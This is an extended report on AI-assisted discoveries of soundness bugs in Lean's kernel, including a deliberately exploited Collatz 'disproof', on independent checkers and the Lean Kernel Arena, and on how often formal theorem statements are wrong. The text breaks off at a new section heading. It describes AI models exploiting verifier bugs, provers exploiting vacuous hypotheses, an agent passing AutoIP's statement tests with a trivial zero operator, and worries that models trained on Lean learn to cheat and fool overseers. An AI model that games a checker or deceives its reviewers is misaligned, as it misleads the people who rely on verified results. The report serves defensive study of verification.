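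In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, who started the Busy Beaver Challenge, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of `False` in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (the independent checker written in Rust), one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The model had better tips from experts when it worked on Rocq, so these counts don't show that Lean's kernel was better than Rocq's.

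The zero for Lean also turned out to be weak evidence that the kernel was sound, because Claude had missed at least one serious bug. The security researcher Jonathan Brossard later reported that the bug behind July's false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture affected every earlier version of Lean 4.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, claimed that independent kernels had caught every soundness bug found in Lean. Until July, this was the main reassurance for anyone worried about relying on a single kernel.

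### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel creates temporary variables while it checks a declaration, such as an h when it checks `fun (h : p) => h`. A finished declaration must not contain a temporary variable like h, because h would stand for a proof that nobody has supplied. The kernel looked for leftover variables in definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

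An attacker could use this bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Someone who can do that has more direct ways to add false theorems, so Lean's developers wrote that the bug created no new line of attack. The bug did not affect comparator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a bug. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture in nearly a century.

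The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses that list to generate a recursor, the rule for induction and recursion on the type. For nested types, the kernel also generates an auxiliary type. If a tree is a node holding a list of smaller trees, the type "tree" appears inside the type "list", and the auxiliary type stands in for "list of trees".

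Some types also take a parameter that their elements never use. For example, a type of lengths might carry the label "metres" while each element contains only a number. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, such an unused parameter disappeared when the kernel generated the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. An ill-formed expression there was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. Lean's elaborator does check these parameters, so anyone exploiting the bug had to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura described the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

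Nanoda did check that spot but had a different bug. When an expression took one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this separately, and the fix was a week old when the Lean bug became known. The "disproof" put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that the official kernel did not check. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

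Brossard (2026), in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, also reports that a hash collision played a part in the exploit. The kernel uses hashes, short codes computed from expressions, and two different expressions can share one. Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1. `#print axioms` listed no axioms for the proof, and `leanchecker` accepted it. Lean (2026) confirmed that the bug worked even against comparator. The proof would therefore have received blue check marks and passed the axiom check, the replay and the comparison with a trusted statement. Only a recent copy of a second kernel could have stopped it.

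People still caught it quickly. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura's team had a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it, and new releases followed. Kumar had apparently never meant to deceive anyone for long. Max's LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes the "disproof" as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. The company uses Candle, a checker that Kumar helped write and that has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could discover the cheat.

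The claim drew attention partly because it was famous and suspicious. An obscure false lemma deep in a large project would not have drawn as much.

### August and September

People found more soundness bugs once they knew where to look. Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code, made for soundness or robustness, in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and another fixed a possible one. Most of the bugs mattered only if hostile code ran beside the kernel. In one, for example, the kernel did not stop authors from using the internal names it gave its auxiliary types.

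Besides the Collatz bug, one other bug affected users of comparator. Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as equal, so when a type is a statement, the kernel restricts what can be read out of its proofs. Without this restriction, an author could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another and read them back, and because the proofs are equal, 0 = 1 would follow. In some cases the kernel failed to detect that a type might turn out to be a statement, so it did not apply the restriction.

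Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three most instructive bugs after using the company's internal models to attack the Lean kernel. Version 4.33.1 fixed them on 21 August, and the notes to version 4.34.0 of 14 September describe the fixes in more detail. According to Lean (2026), ordinary source code does not trigger any of the three, and an author has to construct the input deliberately.

A bug related to the previous one occurred when the kernel couldn't classify a type. The kernel determines whether something is a statement by computing its type as far as it can and checking the result. When this computation got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the input, but it classified it as "not a statement" and skipped the restriction. Another file contained a copy of the same faulty test and needed its own fix.

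An OpenAI agent produced two different proofs of `False` using a bug in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it can miss equalities that hold. For example, it might recognise that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to recognise that A equals C when comparing them directly. To save time, the kernel kept groups of expressions it had found equal. Once it had checked A against B and B against C, all three were in one group, so it treated A and C as equal. Neither result is unsound by itself, because the kernel is allowed to miss an equality. But the result depended on which checks the kernel had done earlier, and a crafted input exploited this to get a recursor whose type disagreed with what it computed. The repaired kernel stores only the result for each pair.

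One bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath any running Lean program, rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion references. Lean could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

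Lean's kernel uses GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large integers, and Lean (2026) warns that versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can cause wrong results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires the newer version, and its kernel will not compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

Lean's developers also added checks for errors nobody has found yet. The kernel used to trust the recursors it generated, but it now type-checks each one and confirms that its computation rules produce results of the expected type. Such checks make the kernel less likely to accept a false proof, but they also make it longer, and the argument for a small checker was that people could read all of it.

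The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September does not belong on this list because the kernel was not at fault. As in the other cases, though, AI was involved. Trail of Bits came across the fault while trying out a new code-review skill for GPT-5.6, and Hulin, Kumar and Selsam also had AI help. After the Collatz case, de Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening", and added that AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

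In these cases a person had told the AI system to look for faults, or might have. Breitner says he has seen no agent exploit a bug without being asked to. DeepSeek's prover is close to a counterexample, since nobody told it to use the flaw in Lean 4.9.0, but that flaw let a proof skip the kernel and was not an error in the kernel's rules. Max is less reassured, pointing out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its staff found all the reported bugs by searching for them or noticed some because a model had cheated during training. This matters because a company can report the bugs it finds by searching, but it may not notice one that a model stumbles on during training.

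### What a second checker adds

The usual answer to a faulty kernel is to run another one. The argument for doing so is about probability:

```
P(A and B accept)  =  P(A accepts)  ×  P(B accepts, given that A does)
```

Suppose two proof checkers, A and B, each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will accept one invalid proof in a million. If B shares a tenth of A's errors, both will accept about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. If B is a faithful copy of A, both will accept one in a thousand, and running B catches no errors that A missed.

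Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official C++ kernel, likely to share some of its bugs and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported the official code for inductive types. The Equational Theories Project used lean4lean as its second checker, which protected it less than a program written from scratch would have. Lean4lean is still useful because Carneiro and others are trying to prove it correct.

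Nanoda has no such ancestry. The table shows how it performed on five faults in the official kernel that it could in principle have caught.

| Fault in the official kernel | Lean release with the fix | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Did not check an unused parameter (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | A week-old copy accepted the proof through its own, unrelated bug |
| Did not notice that some types might be statements | 10 August | Protected users who ran it as well |
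| Called an unclassifiable type "not a statement" | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Gave two answers to one question about equality | 21 August | Rejected both false proofs |
| Let a memory counter overflow | 21 August | Unaffected, as it does not use Lean's runtime |

This is a decent record, but it ends de Moura's claim that independent kernels caught everything. The third row does more damage to the claim than the Collatz case. With Collatz, a user could have been safe by updating nanoda. In August a user with the newest version of both programs would have accepted a false theorem, because two programs by different people in different languages made what looks like the same mistake. (Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, for all its shared code, did not have this bug.)

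Lean kernels can share mistakes partly because people who write new ones have little to work from except the existing one. In January 2026 nanoda accepted "theorems" that weren't statements, which the official kernel forbids. This could not lead to a proof of `False`, and James Hanson asked whether it mattered. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, called the case borderline but thought it best for checkers to agree, because there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, added the check the same evening. Matching the official kernel is sensible for compatibility, but if every checker copies its behaviour, some will copy its errors.

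The probability argument also assumes that invalid proofs arrive by accident. A dishonest author chooses what to submit and needs to find only one invalid proof that fools both checkers, however rarely a random one would. The Collatz "disproof" used two unrelated bugs at once. Kumar believed that the two bugs turned up so close together by coincidence, although he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. If he is right, bugs will turn up close together more often.

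A second checker makes an attacker's work harder, but it doesn't make success a one-in-a-million event. The attacker needs a flaw in each program, with both unpatched at the same time, and has to exploit them in one proof. De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. That was true for the Collatz bug, but August's unclassifiable type got past the current versions of both kernels.

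### The Lean Kernel Arena

It would be harder to get a false proof past many checkers than past two. In January 2026 Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website he runs that tests every checker people submit. By 25 February it had five: the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, a deliberately simple kernel by Breitner and an unfinished one in Python. Breitner promised a drink to anybody who found a hole in his kernel, because each hole would reveal a missing test. By then, writing the tests had already exposed problems in nanoda and lean4lean.

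Each checker receives exported proofs, some valid and some invalid. The arena ranks checkers by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by how long they take to check all of Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support.

The suite grew from 49 invalid and 102 valid proofs at one stage to 97 invalid and 150 valid by 28 November. By then there were 36 checkers, written in Rust, Haskell, C#, Java, Fortran, COBOL, the typesetting language TeX, Solidity (a language for blockchain programs) and x86 assembly. They included con-leche and con-ron, which have a part in the story of the Riemann Hypothesis proof. Nine checkers still accepted between one and six of the invalid proofs, and the other 27 accepted none.

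Some of the 36 entries are closely related. Two are versions of the official kernel. Several others are variants of one another, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, which have the same version code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an earlier entry as a copy of nanoda with one shortcut added. Even so, many more separately written programs were available in November than in February.

Running several checkers also takes little processor time. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of it to check Mathlib, while the three fastest checkers, nano-lean, gruszka and mathgraph, together take less than four minutes.

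A perfect score is limited evidence because the suite contains only the invalid proofs that people have thought of. One of them, "proj-of-stuck-prop", appears to be August's unclassifiable type. Nanoda and the official kernel both reject it now. In June both programs had the same bug, and nobody had a test for it.

Another 30 tests have no right answer. They are corner cases that, as far as anyone knows, don't affect soundness, and checkers may accept or reject them. The official kernel and nanoda disagree on one about nested types. Such disagreements are useful to people looking for bugs, but they also show that Lean's rules are not fully settled outside its own code. Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post with Max and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, would like Lean to have a written logic instead of being defined by whatever the kernel accepts.

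### Is the kernel too big?

Lawrence Paulson, who works on Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and, for all he knew, someone would discover a monstrous new one the next day. He criticized how much work Lean does in its kernel.

The summer's bugs support his view, since several of them were in the code for inductive types, which HOL Light and Isabelle's main logic don't have in their kernels. When a user of those systems defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel builds it from simpler notions and proves its induction rule, and the kernel checks the proof. A mistake in that program leads to an error message, whereas the same mistake in Lean's kernel can lead to a proof of `False`.

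Lean's developers have started to borrow the idea. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones so that a checker for a simpler logic can confirm them. It caught both false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built from the equality bug. A checker that is itself proved correct would be a more thorough remedy. Lean4lean is meant to become one, but its correctness proof still has a few gaps, including nested inductive types, the part of the kernel behind the Collatz bug.

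### The 1979 objection again

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two of the three critics who attacked program verification in 1979, responded in November with *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They ask "Who Checks the Checker?" and call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics.

When Harvey Abramson put this question to them in 1979, they gave it little weight, but they now give it much more. They write that to accept one of the 162 proofs, a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the Lean version, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it, because the compiler might be corrupt. As evidence, they point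 to what Terence Tao has called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs".

The list is wrong about the model's reasoning, which the kernel never receives, but the rest is accurate. Pollack made most of the same points in 1997 without giving up on machine checking. The memory counter and the old GMP library are good examples of the list's points.

DeMillo and Lipton also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on "shared architectural blind spots". But according to de Moura, the two programs had unrelated bugs. August's unclassifiable type would have been a better example of such blind spots.

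Their most serious worry is that errors will spread. Later theorems build on earlier ones, so one false lemma in a shared library could support any number of false results, and nobody will read the library's millions of lines. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse". The danger is real in principle, but after each kernel fix, anyone can recheck the whole library, and a proof that relied on the bug will fail. Lean's kernel as of version 4.35.0 rejects all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs and still accepts all of Mathlib. Journals lack this protection, and the flaw in Noel Baker's proof survived for half a century. Rechecking doesn't help with a bug that nobody has found, though, and it only works if people do it. Brossard's advisory asks organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs.

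The rest of DeMillo and Lipton's argument does not depend on flaws in kernels. A checked proof that nobody can read conveys only whether it was verified, and they see little use in that. They propose that AI developers pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and take questions. That would be a fair test of whether anybody understands the proof, but a poor way to check whether a proof of a hundred thousand lines is correct. An audience in a lecture hall could not have found the unused parameter in Kumar's proof, for example.

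### A bet on the next false proof

Max and Thomas have a $256 bet, which Max wins if, within a year of their post, somebody publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it on the Zulip chat site take 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Max, who has worked on security and formal methods, thinks commercial pressure will lead developers to train models heavily on Lean, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He fears the result would be a model that can fool the kernel and the people and programs that watch over it, and that could fool people in other settings too.

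Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will see through it within two days. Comparator outputs the proof as an inert file, which programmers can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine with any tool. A false proof has to look normal in all of them, and so far false proofs have been brittle. If someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's workings also has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find.

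He worries more about large files. People can audit a small suspicious file by hand, but an AI system can produce a hundred million lines with a small exploit somewhere inside. He also admits that he only briefly analyzes attacks that exploit the theorem statement rather than Lean itself.

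## Whether the formal statement says what was meant, 2025 and 2026

Even a bug-free kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, because it receives only the formula, not the sentence the formula was meant to translate. By 2026 AI systems were writing formal statements as well as proofs, so mistakes in statements mattered more, and people had started to measure how common they were.

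### Three small mistakes

If nothing can satisfy a theorem's hypothesis, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Lean accepts this one:

```
theorem zero_is_one (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 0 = 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below 0, so h contradicts a fact in Lean's library, and anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is harmless because nobody can supply the h it requires. But if the hypotheses are long and the contradiction is hard to see, a reader may take the theorem for a real result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a case in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The formal statement was meant to say that N is the smallest period of a sequence, but it required that no number below N be a period. Every sequence repeats with period 0, so no positive N meets this requirement. A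 prover could use the contradiction to finish the problem without doing any combinatorics.

Arithmetic in a formal statement can also differ from what was meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction on them stops at 0, and 2 − 3 is 0. The formula (n − 1) + 1 = n, which is true in ordinary algebra, is therefore false at n = 0, where the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. The same convention can make a theorem weaker than it looks. A theorem that concludes a − b = 0 would ordinarily establish that a and b are equal, but for Lean's natural numbers it establishes only that a is at most b.

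Lean's functions must return something for every input, so Mathlib uses conventional values, called junk values, where a function is mathematically undefined. Division by zero gives 0, for example. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, describe how a junk value weakened a lemma in AutoIP, a library that AI agents wrote for them. The lemma is about two spaces U and V, where U has finite dimension and V has a larger dimension. Mathlib's simplest dimension function returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space, so the condition "dim U < dim V" fails for every infinite-dimensional V. The formal lemma was true and had a valid proof, but it left out these cases, which the informal lemma covers.

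A definition can also be too narrow. Suppose someone wants to define a bounded function, one whose values never exceed some limit c in size, and types this:

```
def IsBounded (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ c : ℝ, c > 0 → ∀ x, |f x| ≤ c
```

The definition of "bounded" uses "for every c" where "for some c" was meant. If f(x) is not zero at some x, the condition fails for c = |f(x)|/2, so only the function that is zero everywhere counts as bounded. "Every bounded function is continuous" is false in ordinary mathematics, but it has a short, valid proof under this definition.

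Clason and colleagues found the same kind of slip in a theorem that had been in print for decades. The theorem concerns methods for recovering an unknown x from noisy measurements, and appears in a standard 1996 textbook and in Clason's own lecture notes. In a simple case, its hypothesis requires the error to be at most c·√(δρ) for every positive ρ, where δ is the noise level, c is fixed, and ρ limits the size of x. When x = 0, ρ can be arbitrarily small, so the error must be 0 and the method must return 0 for all data within δ of 0. Many standard methods are linear, with settings chosen from the noise level alone. A linear method that returns 0 for small data returns 0 for all data, so it can satisfy the hypothesis and converge only if the measurements never depend on x. The textbook applied the theorem correctly to one method, but also claimed that every method in the book met the hypothesis.

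Mistakes that make a statement false usually come to light because nobody can prove it. Kevin Buzzard, who led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A definition says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again.

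### How often statements are wrong

Counts of faulty formal statements differ widely, even for the same benchmark. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements in miniF2F, and that most of the problems had been simplified. Annotators for *Discover and Prove* (2026) found only about 15 misaligned statements in the benchmark, which has 488 problems in its full version. The two groups may have read different versions, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited seven, and they probably used different standards for what counts as an error.

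Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for known sources of error, such as division by a number that might be zero. The programs gave 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. For 398 of the warnings, a machine could certify that something was wrong. In 79 cases, the programs found concrete values that disproved the statement. These figures aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms. Another 199 warnings concerned axioms in a single benchmark.

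They also tested how such defects affect scores. They corrected 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, so a benchmark with both kinds of error can still produce a plausible score.

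The most careful sample, in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), has only 50 theorems from a leading journal. People formalised the theorems and reviewed the results, then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the findings themselves. The audits found nothing important for 32 papers. In seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. In the other 11, or 22 percent of the sample, the formal statement contained a mistake that the human reviewers had missed.

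The same work reports that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, held 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for wrong ones. The share of statements that were ever wrong may be below 14 percent, because some may have needed several fixes. It could also be higher, because some errors may not have been found.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) covers competition problems that three AI models had translated into Lean. Two small provers together flagged 5.4 percent of the translations as unfaithful. The rate was 4.7 percent on one set of general problems and 12.2 percent on problems from a 2025 competition. The true rate is probably higher, because the method depends on what the provers manage to prove. The larger prover alone flagged 4.8 percent and the smaller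 one 3.6 percent, and Lean accepted no candidate answer for more than half of the statements.

An exact translation can still be false if the source statement is false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation on 227 statements from four university textbooks, and lists 18 that were false as printed or had lost context when they were extracted.

### Claims to have solved open problems

A formal statement that is weaker than intended is most misleading when it has a famous name attached. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124 from a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The formal version of Problem 480 mistakenly had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

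On 28 December 2025 Jason Rute started a discussion on the Lean Zulip, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, about what a claimed solution should have to show (Rute, 2025). Amateurs had begun using Lean to argue that their proofs were correct, and professional mathematicians were letting AI systems translate theirs into Lean. Rute wanted clear public guidance, more testing of comparator, and challenge files for well-known open problems, each written before anyone claimed a solution and importing nothing beyond Mathlib.

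Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a text box for proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis, which would either congratulate the sender or list the errors. He thought the formal statement was unlikely to be wrong in that case, because many people had already examined Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Joseph Myers pointed out that most open problems were further from having such a well-examined statement. Formal Conjectures had needed more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files that were not in Mathlib, and any definition in them could be wrong.

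Timothy Chow noted that experts can agree in advance on a formal statement of a famous conjecture. For an ordinary lemma in a preprint, he thought it very hard for the average referee to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, even when the author is honest and helpful. He suggested setting that problem aside for the time being, but AI companies made it urgent within a year.

Boris Alexeev noted that the community's guidance page for would-be solvers did not mention "misformalization", which he considered the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Buzzard doubted that better guidance would reach the people who most needed it, because they would believe their chatbot instead.

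### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem statement had been published long in advance, in ordinary mathematical language, but mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem as stated.

The equations describe the velocity u of a fluid such as water:

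```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u  =  ν Δu  −  ∇p  +  f
div u  =  0
```

The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side gives the effects of viscosity ν, pressure p, and an outside force f, such as stirring. The second line means that the fluid doesn't compress. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth, or whether some quantity, such as the speed, can become infinite in finite time.

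Clay's official description offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them can win the prize:

| | With no outside force, every smooth start stays smooth | With some smooth start and smooth force, smoothness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid fills all of space | A | C |
| Flow repeats periodically in space | B | D |

If the unforced equations broke down, C or D would follow, because both allow the force to be zero. But a proof of C would not settle A, since both could be true. OpenAI says it proved C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

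An author who proves C or D may choose the force f. Anyone can invent a flow and a pressure, put them into the equation and solve for f. The hard part is inventing a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. In Mint's account of OpenAI's construction, a vortex spirals in towards a point, where the terms of the equation grow very large but cancel.

Gusev and Bernal Neira write that most people mean the unforced versions when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI opened its announcement by stating that the equations can develop a singularity, and didn't mention a force there. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Clay said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". It also said it would evaluate the result and assign credit under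 its own rules, without hurrying. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

Whether the Lean statement expresses C or D is a separate question. A formal version has to state that, for some starting flow and some force that both meet Clay's conditions, no smooth solution exists. Proving that no solution exists becomes easy if the definition of a solution is too demanding, just as `IsBounded` excluded nearly every function. It also becomes easier if the definition of a smooth force is too loose, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce blowup with rough forces. People have to rule out both errors by reading the definitions.

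*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6 Astra did the Lean work in 17 hours, so the company's systems produced both the argument and its formal version. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought an error in coding the statement was more likely than a fault in Lean, but added that somebody had presumably checked the statement by then. Later that month, Gusev and Bernal Neira still counted comparing the formal statement with the intended one as part of an unfinished independent review. The first two papers by other researchers took the construction as given and did not check the proof.

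The evidence for the proof itself was better. In October de Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that it had passed when members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves. But in November Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) still wrote in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* that nobody had independently reviewed the result. So the proof of the formal statement looks sound, but confidence that this statement is C or D depends mainly on trusting OpenAI. Whether C and D should count as the Navier–Stokes problem is for Clay and mathematicians to decide.

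In the blog post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed that people were using Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others could follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working towards the same result with Levent Alpöge, held back one theorem because its Lean check wasn't finished. When the Lean file comes out before the readable paper, outsiders have to rely mainly on the formal statement to learn what the author has proved.

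### The October release

The 722 manuscripts released on 6 October raised Chow's harder problem hundreds of times, since most of the theorems were not famous conjectures with agreed formal statements. Published counts of the formalised ones differ. DeMillo and Lipton gave 162 with Lean proofs. Buzzard said around 45 percent had some Lean code, and elsewhere in the same post counted 290 theorems with Lean code.

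The first of Buzzard's four questions about any such project is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For about 38 of the 290 papers it does not, because the Lean code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code instead proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean" will easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

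Buzzard wrote on 12 November that people had not yet systematically done the comparisons for the others, although he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had published challenge files for comparator, but the proofs also came from OpenAI. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. That is some evidence that the formalised part is more reliable.

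A correct statement with a checked proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct either. Clason and colleagues gave their agents written proofs that used the faulty textbook theorem. The agents produced correct Lean proofs that didn't use it, so the gap in the written argument doesn't show in the finished library. Clason and colleagues cite a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that raises the same problem for Navier–Stokes.

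### Stating the theorem first

Fixing the statement before anybody has a proof prevents authors from adjusting it to suit what they can prove. A public leaderboard on Lean's website sets its problems beforehand and checks solutions with a tool called comparator. This approach works best if the mathematics is already in Mathlib. Clason and colleagues note that the final statement in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is compared with Mathlib's statement, which unfolds to four lines of definitions. The statement is short, but Buzzard puts the whole proof at 13 million lines.

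The method is much weaker when the definitions are new. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture for Formal Conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. People who write statements in advance also make mistakes, as the 511 fixes show. A new theorem in a preprint has no earlier statement to match.

### Reading it

Someone who knows the field can often see a mistake quickly, as with Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Authors can help by printing the relevant code. The appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026), about a partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis, reproduces its counting definitions and the statements of one main theorem. Those statements have no hypotheses, so they can't contain a contradictory one. The reader still has to understand the definitions and trust the display, which Wiedijk and Adams had shown can mislead.

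AutoIP's organisers put each statement in its own file so that reviewers never have to open a proof. For each review, they record fingerprints of the informal text, the formal statement and everything these depend on. The review expires if any of these change, but not if only the proof does. By early November the authors had read only 25 of the 51 theorems stated in Lean, and they call this reading the bottleneck.

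A large library can make the definitions behind a formal statement too hard for anyone to check. The AI company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement, and he has not met anybody who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

AI reviewers read everything, with mixed results. Claude Opus 5 judged 17 of AutoIP's 224 statements and definitions mismatched. After the reorganisation, Claude Opus 5.5 found one mismatch across three rounds, but Clason and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the newer model. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but about three in four of its alarms were false. The Annals audits used newer models and caught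 mistakes that people had missed, which strongly supports adding AI readers but gives less support for relying on them alone.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement that an AI judge called faithful even though its hypotheses contradict each other. The statement, about the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, assumed that a sequence lists all the zeros in one quarter of the plane in order of increasing real part. But some of those zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first in the list. No such sequence exists, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Only an automatic test for contradictory hypotheses caught the error.

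### Testing it

Simple tests work for definitions too. Trying to prove that the constant function 1 is bounded would have exposed `IsBounded` at once.

For AutoIP, a program generated 503 tests of the formal statements. For each statement, agents had to give one case in which the hypotheses hold and one in which they fail. The tests revealed the problem with the textbook theorem only at the second attempt. At first, an agent passed by satisfying the hypothesis with the zero operator on a trivial space. When the organisers began to require non-trivial examples, this theorem was the only one that still needed the zero operator. An AI review then worked out why, and the organisers removed the theorem.

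Such tests would not have caught the weakened lemma about dimensions, since its hypotheses hold in ordinary cases. They would also miss an extra hypothesis that is satisfiable but shouldn't be there.

Buzzard regards the existence of Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If somebody had mistyped the definition of one group on the list, the list would probably lack that group and the theorem would be false. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, but none against mistakes that make it too easy to prove, such as an entry so loosely defined that every group fits it.

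### Stating it twice

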